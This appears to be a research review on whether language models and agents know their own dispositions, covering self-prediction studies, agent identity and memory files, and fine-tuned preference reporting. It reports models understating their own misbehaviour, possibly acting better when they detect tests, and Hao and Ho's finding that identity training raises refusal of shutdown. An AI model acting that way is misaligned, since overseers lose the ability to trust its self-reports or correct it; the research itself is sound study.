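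Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that a model is, on average, better than other models at predicting features of its own next output, such as the fifth word or the choice it will make in an ethical dilemma.

Both studies concern a model's response to a particular input. A model can run that input through its own weights and report the result, which no other model can do as easily. But running one input doesn't show how often the model responds a certain way across many. So a model may have privileged access to what it is about to decide about one patient, yet be no better than an outside reader at estimating how often it gives way under pressure.

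### The flattering shift

Models tend to describe themselves more favorably than they describe AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models given only a description of the evaluation predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower, on average, than their prediction for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. Asking about themselves rather than AI agents in general had no effect on their predictions for demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering.

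This doesn't always make the first-person answer less accurate. For choosing wrong answers that score higher, models underestimated their own rate by only 2 points on average, but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31 points. Across all the evaluations, though, models underestimated their own rates by 19 points, and by 42 points for using forbidden tools under pressure.

Explaining what the researchers were measuring made the denials stronger. Given a general description, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated its average rate of choosing wrong answers for points at 75%. Its estimate was 0% when the description specified that this meant picking an answer it believed was wrong.

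One explanation is that models tend to answer "would you do this?" by saying how they ought to behave, and "how often would a typical assistant do this?" with a forecast. Blandfort and Pawar compared answers to the same question in both forms. In 27% of the pairs, the model gave exactly zero for itself and a higher figure for assistants in general. The reverse happened in 3%.

An outside observer's inference would not contain this self-flattering shift. A first-person answer therefore partly reflects something other than the evidence, which makes it less useful as a warning of misbehavior. Blandfort and Pawar measured the shift for descriptions and test questions but not for predictions from a record, so the shift might be smaller when a model is shown a list of its own failures.

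### Training on the record

A developer could also put the record into the model's weights. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They chose this gap because models differ more in it than in their overall rates of agreement. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes". The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured.

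The training worked, but it also changed the behavior. The table shows correlations on kinds of questions the researchers left out of the training.

| Model | Its predictions and its behavior, before training | Trained model's predictions and its new behavior | Trained model's predictions and its old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
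| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

The same weights produce a model's self-description and its behavior, so teaching it the description shifts the behavior and makes the description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The developer could measure the behavior again and retrain, but would have to repeat this until a round of training left the behavior unchanged. After training, Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as their main example of a model describing its old behavior, but in their figures Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better. Gemma's behavior barely changed, so it hardly has this problem.

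The improvements were also narrow. Gemma became much better at predicting where it would show demographic bias (a gain of 0.41), but the average of the other models also became better at predicting Gemma (by 0.12), because training had made Gemma more typical. Training didn't consistently improve predictions made from the exact test questions. The researchers also trained models to predict features of single answers, using a method from Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its descriptions of its own dispositions barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

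A model doesn't seem to learn more about itself from training on its own record than another model would. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own behavior and each other's. After the same training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Other researchers have found in related tests that models predict themselves better than other models do, so the question is open for larger models and other tasks.

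### Limits of the evidence

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expectations before scoring the final test conditions. Nine held up, one held up in part, and three did not. One that failed was that larger and smaller models would be equivalent in their self-reports. The larger models scored only 0.02 higher, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48, which could easily be chance with so few models). The newest models in the study date from about the first half of 2026, and the researchers used written reasoning only at its lowest setting.

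Five of the nine evaluations are single exchanges. In the other four, the model takes a series of actions in a longer scenario, and a model that saw "the exact test questions" saw only the scenario's opening. Its poor predictions may reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction, as well as ignorance of itself.

A model might also know its tendencies and decline to admit them. The researchers tried several ways around this, including a survey technique in which the model reports how many items on a list it would do, but not which ones. None worked in general, although a slang version of the question got one model to give informative answers about forbidden tools. The researchers can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its tendencies from one that won't admit them.

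The stronger models may also have recognized the evaluations as tests. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in 20 attempts at each of the 24 versions of the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. Blandfort and Pawar excluded these cases because a rate that is always zero leaves nothing to predict. But if models behave better when they detect a test, the rates of harmful action measured elsewhere could also be too low, and a self-report that disagrees with the benchmark could be right about the model's ordinary behavior.

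## What happens when an agent keeps and rereads a record of its own actions?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what a model read about itself. An agent, a model that software runs in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again, often writes the text it later reads about itself. It may run for weeks across many separate conversations, and it can carry information from one to the next only through stored text. Other models that read the same record describe the agent as accurately as it describes itself, so the accuracy of its self-description depends largely on what the record contains.

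### From log to identity file

Designs differ, but they share a sequence. Suppose an agent receives the ten offers from the first section over ten days.

1. After each offer, the software or the agent logs what happened, for example "took the gamble, won nothing".
2. The log soon grows too long to reread in full, so a program selects the entries that seem recent, important or relevant.
3. The software asks the model what these entries show, and the model answers, "I'm comfortable with risk." Developers call this step reflection.
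4. The software saves the answer in a text file that describes the agent.
5. Whenever the agent starts again, the software puts that file into its context before any task.

The agent can now say that it likes risk even in a new conversation that contains none of the gambles. This complicates the fresh-context test, because the agent's report could come from the file. Experimenters therefore have to turn off such memory, as Lehr and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

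The reflection step comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each character at the start. The software logged what the character did and noticed, and the model rated the importance of each entry from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a breakup). When the character had to act, the software showed the model the entries that scored highest on recency, importance and relevance to the situation.

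A character reflected whenever the ratings of its latest entries added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model read the 100 newest entries and proposed three questions that those entries could answer, such as what a student named Klaus Mueller was passionate about. The software looked up entries relevant to each question. The model then drew conclusions and cited the entries behind them, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The conclusions went into the log, where later reflections could build on them.

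Reflection changed the answers, including whom Klaus said he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he named the neighbor he ran into most often, but with them he named Maria, who shared his interest in research.

At regular intervals, the software also looked up entries about each character's "core characteristics" and had the model summarize them. Many later prompts included this summary. The summary combined the researchers' opening description with the character's later actions, so if it fits the character, that is weak evidence that the model inferred the description from behavior.

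### Agents that write their own identity files

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple current design with two text files. SOUL.md specifies the agent's personality, values and limits, and MEMORY.md is a log that the software adds to after every exchange.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) went further and let agents rewrite their identity files. Six agents ran on the open internet from spring 2026, each with a limited budget for its own running costs. Each agent stores its memories as short statements, and the model judges how they relate to one another. Background programs turn recent activity into pairs of actions and outcomes, which the model evaluates in words. Recurring lessons go into a POLICY file on how to act. Another program looks for patterns in the memories and proposes edits to the SOUL and IDENTITY files, which contain the agent's description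 of itself. The software loads all these files each time it wakes the agent.

At first, the software woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up only to go back to sleep. In its logs, it described a self without memories that read its predecessor's diary each time it woke. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its SOUL file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." Masumori and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a stable identity.

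The researchers measured whether the agents became more distinct from one another. Between early April and mid-May, the agents' unprompted writing became easier to tell apart, while their group chat stayed nearly indistinguishable. Their separate memories probably contributed, but the agents also ran on models from four families, the researchers kept changing the software, and the measure reflects what agents write about more than their character. The measure also doesn't show whether the SOUL files described the agents accurately.

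In one of the software changes, the researchers relabeled the turns in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other", so that an agent would not reread its own words as an assistant's. The share of activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply. However, the researchers had also removed an instruction telling the agents they had no independent goals, so the new labels may not have caused the rise.

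### MicroVerse: what do agents change about themselves?

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, built a simulation to track such revisions. Its 25 agents, all run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert without enough water for everyone. Each has a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the characters range from a caring medic to a violent raider. On every turn, the agent sees both its original profile, which never changes, and its current profile, which it can edit.

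The agent writes its own memories and rates their importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of new memories add up to a set total, the software shows it the most important ones alongside both profiles and asks whether to revise the current profile. The prompt includes a note that most reflections change nothing.

To measure drift, a program compares the moral boundaries in the original profile with those in later versions. It counts a boundary as modified only if the old and new wording score at least 0.8 on one measure of textual similarity and 0.85 on another. For example, one agent changed a promise not to "kill" people who were no threat into a promise not to "kill or harm" them, which counted as a modification. The program counts all other differences as additions or removals. In the later of the two experiments, the software also saved every profile at fixed intervals, so that the data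 would not come only from moments when an agent chose to revise its profile.

The first experiment had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three levels of water consumption. The agents added 111 moral boundaries. Although the prompts never mention self-deception, 27 of these boundaries (24%) were about the agents' own rationalizations or inaccurate descriptions of themselves, more than any other theme. For instance, an exiled negotiator added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

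The second experiment varied the total that triggers reflection, with one 40-turn run for each setting.

| Importance total needed for reflection | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average turn of the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

A higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to revise, so this result is expected. Only eight of 75 agents changed anything, which is too few to show whether the threshold affects what they write.

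The negotiator's new rule implies that it had previously done nothing and called that a strategy. Someone could check this self-report, because the software logs every action. Ng and colleagues plan to compare the action logs with the agents' memories but have not yet done so, and they warn that a revised boundary is not evidence of self-knowledge. Showing an agent two versions of itself may prompt it to write a story about personal change, since language models are trained on many such stories. The researchers also have not yet run agents without assigned characters, which would show what the model writes by default.

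The sample is also skewed, since agents have to survive long enough to reflect. Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs. In one of the other three, he completed no trades but revised his profile five times, and ended up describing himself as "capable of self-deception".

### Do models lower their estimates after seeing themselves fail?

A model's claims about its ability are easier to check than its claims about its character. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models act as programming contractors. Each model saw nine Python tasks, one at a time, and for each it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The earlier tasks, decisions, code and results stayed in context.

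The researchers drew the tasks from two pools, one that the tested models had all solved and one that they had all failed. They adjusted the pools for two newer models. Over 512 sequences, half of the tasks came from each pool. A model that accepted every task would break even, while a model that predicted its own successes and failures perfectly would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per task.

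The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer tasks and were earning much more by the ninth task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. Every model was still overconfident at the end, when its average estimated chance of success was above 50%.

The models that improved mostly became more cautious. They got only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks they could solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence estimates fell much less than the share of tasks it accepted. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since each model's decisions closely fit a rule of accepting only tasks above some confidence level. If a model requires 80% confidence and rates most tasks at 82%, a drop of five points would make it decline most of them.

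A model can take its failures into account and still give an average estimate above 50%. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 80% and gives that as much weight as ten earlier tasks, eight of them solved. If it then solves four of eight new tasks, its estimate should fall to 12 in 18, or 67%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, which is harder to justify.

The experiment has two limits as a test of self-perception. The researchers told models in the instructions that accepting a task and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", so the models didn't have to infer this themselves. They also didn't show the same record to a different model. A model that became cautious may have concluded only that these tasks were hard, which any reader of the record could have inferred.

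Rereading its own work can also make a model more overconfident. In another experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models could read everything they had done, but nobody told them whether it was correct.

### A description that changes the behavior it describes

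An agent that writes "I like risk" in its identity file and rereads it before every offer may gamble more often. The additional gambles it logs then support the description, creating a feedback loop between its behavior and its self-description.

Rereading its own record might correct some of an agent's errors about itself more easily than others. An agent that overestimates its programming ability will accept tasks, fail some of them, and have reason to lower its estimate. An agent that underestimates its ability will decline tasks, and in Barkan and colleagues' setup, a declined task gave the model no information about whether it would have succeeded.

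The clearest evidence that a self-description can change behavior comes from Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a separate version of each of five open models for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. Each set of 1,200 short dialogues stated what counts as the same self and what would end it. They removed anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

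They then tested the models' choices. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed ending one of these five things while keeping the others. In another, only three of the five could carry over to a new deployment, and the model ranked them. The table shows changes from the original models in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Refuses a proposal to end it | Ranks it first to keep |
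|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 |
| Its model family | +27 | +55 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

(A running process can't carry over, and a family continues either way, so the ranking used the conversation history and an archive of earlier versions instead.)

The models became more resistant to some changes and less resistant to others. In 14 of 20 comparisons, they became less likely to refuse a proposal to end something they had not learned to identify with. Models trained to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the original models. When the replacement was an unrelated system, they approved 18% of the time, compared with 58%.

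This evidence supports only the second half of the loop, from self-description to behavior. Hao and Ho wrote the descriptions, so the models did not infer them from their own actions. Fine-tuning also puts a description into the weights, while an agent's identity file is text in its context. The behavior consisted of choices in hypothetical scenarios, and each version had one training run.

Identity text in the context has less consistent effects. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same description of a rule-following assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, then pressured the models to break workplace rules. The text raised compliance with the rules by 5.8 percentage points in Gemma, from 91% to 97%, but had no clear effect on GLM (−0.2) or DeepSeek (+1.2). Those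 two already complied more than 90% of the time without it, so they had limited room to improve.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) came closer to testing the whole loop. Tallam replaced an agent's description of itself as careful with one that emphasized decisive answers, then let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks. The score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the change remained.

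However, the memories came from users who wanted quick answers, which would give any agent a reason to answer quickly. To show that the edited self-description had a lasting effect, Tallam would have needed to test an agent that stayed "careful" throughout with the same users. The experiment also used very few tasks and a single family of models.

### How a stored record can mislead

An agent that logs only what seems important has a biased sample of its own behavior. MicroVerse's scoring guide gives routine events a 1 and reserves the highest scores for moments when an agent nears a moral boundary or acts on a central value. Suppose a cautious agent gambles on 12 of 40 offers and takes the sure thing on the other 28. It logs every gamble but only one in seven sure things, so its memory contains 12 gambles and 4 sure things. As in the first section, assume that risk-takers gamble 80% of the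 time and cautious agents 30%, and that there are fifty cautious agents for every risk-taker. A risk-taker is about 860 times more likely than a cautious agent to have produced these 16 entries, so an ideal reader who took the log at face value would put the odds at 860 to 50 and be about 95% sure that the agent is a risk-taker. Yet the agent gambled on 30% of its offers, the rate assumed for cautious agents. A reader who knew the logging rule could correct for it by counting each sure thing seven times.

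Ng and colleagues plan to compare actions with memories, which would measure this error. Until then, the nearest evidence is that some models claim successful work as their own more readily than failures, which could bias a log in the same way. Software that automatically records every exchange avoids the problem at the logging stage, but it still has to select what the agent rereads.

Summaries cause a different problem when they replace the evidence. "Gambled on 12 of 40 offers" can become "sometimes takes risks" and then "likes risk", and a later reader can't recover the 12 or the 40. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, with an example rather than a measurement, how the strength of a stored preference can drift as a model repeatedly summarizes its memory. Park and colleagues' design partly addresses this by linking each conclusion to the entries behind it. They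 also found that when they summarized all of one character's experiences, her answer about her passions became vague, and that selecting relevant memories worked better.

Kang and colleagues report that Goyal and Ray found compressed notes raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points when a different model took over, while notes in a fixed format transferred reliably. These results measure how well the notes support a task, which may differ from how well they describe the agent.

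When an operator replaces the model behind an agent, the new model inherits a file in which "I" refers to the old model. This gives it false memories, and models are often poor at recognizing text that isn't theirs. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the file recorded decisions that none of the three models had made. The models said they were strongly committed to the rules in every run, yet broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. They said so just as strongly without the file, so the experiment can't show how an inherited record affects self-reports, only how it affects behavior. Telling the models that their underlying system had changed, and that they should keep to their documented identity, made no significant difference to compliance.

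An agent can also mistake the effect of a situation for a trait. If a user asked for every gamble and the log records only the gambles, the agent will later conclude that it likes risk. Similarly, half of the tasks given to Barkan and colleagues' contractors came from a pool that the models had all failed. A model that concluded "I solve about half of the programming tasks I see" would have been right about the experiment but possibly wrong about programming in general. The essay experiments come closest to measuring this error, because GPT-4o's stated view of Putin shifted even after essays it had been ordered to write, although priming could explain much of that shift. GPT-4o could still read the order when it gave its opinion, whereas an agent that rereads a one-line summary weeks later may have no trace of the order.

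## Can a model describe a trained preference when it has no record to read?

A model that has accepted eight out of ten gambles can reread the conversation and call itself risk-seeking, and an agent can draw the same conclusion from its memory files. To remove both sources of evidence, researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a new disposition, then ask about it in a fresh context with no memory files. If AI assistants don't usually have that disposition, a generic self-description will be wrong, so a correct answer has to come from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

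Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues used this design in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they trained models to choose between a risky and a safe option in many invented scenarios. The examples always favored the same kind of option but never labeled it risky or safe. Models trained to choose the risky options then described themselves as risky. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on code with security holes, could state, "The code I write is insecure."

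These are broad traits, and a question such as "risk or safety?" has only two possible answers. A later experiment required much more detailed answers.

### Choosing for Macbeth

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how heavily they weighed each feature of the things they chose between. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters, with one kind of decision per character. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height.

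For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. They measured each attribute as a fraction of its possible range, multiplied it by its weight, and added the results. The character always chose the option with the higher total. In this invented example, the third column shows how far condo A exceeds condo B on each attribute.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | A's lead over B | Weight × lead |
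|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Ceiling height | +90 | 0.2 | +18 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.5 | +10 |
| Walkability | −70 | 0.4 | −28 |
| Quiet | +10 | 0.3 | +3 |
| Total | | | −17 |

Condo A is larger, taller, brighter, quieter and easier to walk from, but Macbeth takes condo B.

The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices for each character, or 5,000 in all. The examples never mentioned the weights. They then compared what each model did with what it reported.

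1. The model made 50 new choices for each character, each in its own conversation. From these, the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using, with a standard method (logistic regression) that finds the weights under which the choices are most probable. This step was necessary because a model might not have fully learned its lessons. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
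2. In ten more conversations per character, the model saw two options and reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to +100. The researchers averaged the ten reports.
3. The researchers correlated the reported weights with the estimated ones across all 500 attributes.

Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large condos with high ones. A model that had learned nothing about Macbeth could still guess that he likes large, bright condos, as most people do, but such guesses would be wrong about half the time.

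The model reported its weights in a separate conversation from its choices, so it couldn't look back at them. It was also instructed not to write down the decision it was reporting on. It had to answer with only the five numbers and their labels, which left it almost no text in which to reason.

A common-sense report could still have been partly right if fine-tuning had only partly replaced a model's original tastes, because its choices would still reflect some of them. The researchers checked this by asking the original models, without the fine-tuning, the same questions.

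### How accurate were the reports?

Suppose a fine-tuned model's choices imply exactly the weights in the Macbeth example. The table compares those weights with a common-sense guess and two possible reports, all invented.

| Attribute | Weight implied by the choices | Common-sense guess | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | +70 | +30 | +10 |
| Ceiling height | +90 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
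| Natural light | +20 | +80 | −30 | −20 |
| Walkability | −70 | +60 | −20 | −30 |
| Quiet | +10 | +50 | +40 | +40 |
| Correlation with the choices | | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.74 |

Both reports correctly identify ceiling height as the strongest attraction and walkability as a drawback. Both also get floor area and natural light the wrong way round, although Report 2's error is smaller. The real results fall in the same range.

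| What the model had trained on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| The characters' choices | +0.54 | +0.50 |
| The choices, then examples of accurate reports | +0.74 | +0.75 |

The models could describe preferences that they had learned only from examples, with nothing in context that showed those preferences. The correlation of 0.54 means their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, though noise in the estimated weights lowers the correlation. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

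For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The models therefore couldn't have memorized the answers and must have become better at describing what the earlier training had taught them.

Singh and colleagues regard this as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights too. The researchers got their answer key this way. The model therefore has an advantage only over an outsider limited to a single conversation.

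### Do the gains carry over to preferences nobody trained?

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models choose on behalf of 100 characters who had not appeared in any training, for example by picking a cereal as Jean Valjean. The models had to rely on their ideas of what each character would like. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

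The researchers conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their decisions more generally. That would be valuable, because most of the tendencies a developer wants to know about weren't trained deliberately. But the weights for the new characters weren't random, so common sense could explain accurate reports in this test. A model could use the assumption that Valjean would want cheap cereal both to choose and to report, and training on reports may have taught it to express common sense in numbers. The experiment had no control to check this, such as training a different model in the same way and testing whether it described GPT-4o's choices equally well.

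It's also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. The models were reporting Macbeth's preferences, and may have learned them as facts about Macbeth. Language models can often state a pattern they have seen only in scattered examples. For example, Wang and colleagues studied models that trained on the distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities and could then name the city, and models that trained on the inputs and outputs of a hidden function and could then describe it. Describing Macbeth's taste in condos may take the same skill. Betley's result is closer to self-knowledge in this respect, because those models were describing themselves.

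### The choices come first

A model that learns to act on a preference isn't automatically able to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose parameters researchers can examine. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. Every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between its choices and the intended preference weights. Only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, meaning their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

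They also tracked a version of the largest model with better-tuned training settings.

| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was never trained on reports, so its reports became accurate through further practice at choosing. Google's Gemma 4 models didn't show this delay. When a Gemma model's reports became accurate, they improved along with its choices, but this happened only in the model with 31 billion weights.

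To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at where each model stored its preferences among the layers that process text in sequence. The preferences in the later, more accurate Qwen3 model sat five or six layers earlier than in the less accurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference has to be stored early enough for that machinery to use it. They tested this on the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which described its preferences inaccurately after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but were at or below chance when they trained only later layers.

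The researchers then tested whether the same weights produced both the choices and the reports. They taught the accurate and inaccurate versions of the 32-billion-weight model the preferences of new characters, storing each character in a small set of added weights. For each set, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 across 32 sets from the accurate version and 0.08 across 32 from the inaccurate one. Scores from the two versions overlapped, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably judge a single model.

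This is evidence that an accurate report and the choices it describes can share a cause inside the model. If fine-tuning had instead stored a separate description of Macbeth's preferences, the parts of the model that produced the reports would have been largely unrelated to the parts that produced the choices.

### How small a change is enough?

For broad traits such as a taste for risk, a tiny change to a model can produce both the behavior and the self-report. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models. They trained one model on risky economic choices, another on insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it tries to get a user to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it first.

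They used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. At its smallest size, called rank 1, the addition to a layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + *α b* (*a* · *x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* is its original weights, and *α* is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only *a* and *b*. The layer adds the direction *b* to its output in proportion to how well its input matches the pattern *a*. Bozoukov and colleagues applied this change to a single layer. They also tried a steering vector, which is even simpler because it adds the same direction to the activations whatever the input.

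The table gives the share of answers in which the model correctly described its trained behavior.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The steering vector did about as well as the much larger change on everything except the game. A single constant direction cannot store a record of past choices, and it has no obvious way to monitor them.

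Wang and colleagues had already found the same thing for risk in Gemma 3 12B. To examine what the vector represented, they listed the ten words it promoted most strongly in a model trained on safe choices. These included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also "clarinet", which has no clear link to caution. They hypothesize that the original model already has a general concept of caution, which it uses for many tasks, and that fine-tuning strengthens this concept.

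On this account, the self-report is correct even though the model consulted nothing about itself. An actor playing a cautious man would turn down bets and, if asked in character, say that he dislikes risk. He wouldn't need to remember the bets, because both responses follow from the role. A researcher can test for such a general shift by asking the trained model how other people or other assistants would choose. If it now expects everyone to gamble, its answer about itself is not very informative.

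Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. The risk vector made a model call its code insecure only about 20% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to activate a general ability for self-knowledge. The researchers suggest that models may adopt a separate persona for each situation.

A general shift in character explains Betley's results better than the results on Macbeth's choice of condos, because turning up one concept can make a model cautious about everything but can't give it 500 random weights for 100 characters.

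Another complication is that Kocielnik and colleagues found separate directions for stated and actual risk-taking in models without such fine-tuning. When they combined a direction of each kind with opposite signs, the model's stated and actual appetite for risk moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. So a model without this fine-tuning doesn't seem to have one "risk" setting that governs both. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might strengthen a link that is weak beforehand. The difference between their results and those of Wang and colleagues could also come from the tests, since Kocielnik and colleagues used games, while Wang and colleagues used written scenarios with two options.

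### Inference during training

The fresh context rules out one form of the self-perception hypothesis, in which the model reads its record when it answers. The model could still have made the inference earlier, during training. The thousands of examples of risky choices are themselves a behavioral record, though researchers wrote them. Training could have turned that record into a stored fact, "I am risk-seeking", which the model later retrieves without needing the examples.

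Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, name this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an experimenter's change to a model causes an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. For example, a model that calls itself risk-seeking because it has stored that fact would keep saying so even if it stopped being risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that the behavior and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett argue that the distinction matters for safety because training can't store facts about every situation a model will meet, so reports based on stored facts may be wrong in unfamiliar ones.

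Self-simulation would also survive a fresh context, and Binder and colleagues tested for it by comparing how well models predict themselves and each other.

One way to look for a stored fact is to change the disposition a second time and see whether the model's report changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They first fine-tuned the models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned them again on the same questions with correct answers. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to provocative prompts for harmfulness and asked the models, in fresh contexts, questions such as whether they were good or evil, or harmless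 or harmful.

The models' harmfulness and their self-ratings of it both started near zero on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on wrong answers, harmfulness averaged 0.71 and self-ratings 0.62. After training on correct answers, harmfulness fell to 0.43 and self-ratings to 0.14, so the first round of training hadn't permanently set the self-ratings. The training data contained only trivia, so the models can't have learned to call themselves harmful from statements in the examples. A general change of character explains this well, since a villainous character would both give harmful replies and describe itself as villainous.

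The second round suggests that a model's self-reports can differ from its behavior. In the two smaller models, the self-ratings recovered much further than the replies did, while the harmfulness of the full-sized GPT-4.1 fell to 0.18, close to where it started. Part of the mismatch could come from the scoring, since the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that had mostly recovered but still gave an occasional very harmful answer would score badly, yet could reasonably rate itself as fairly harmless.

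### When the question gives no hint

In these experiments, the researchers specified what the model should report on. Bozoukov and colleagues asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes. Models do much worse when the question is open. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of the same model, each with a known behavior, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. In tests on three sizes of Qwen3, the models named their trained behavior less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

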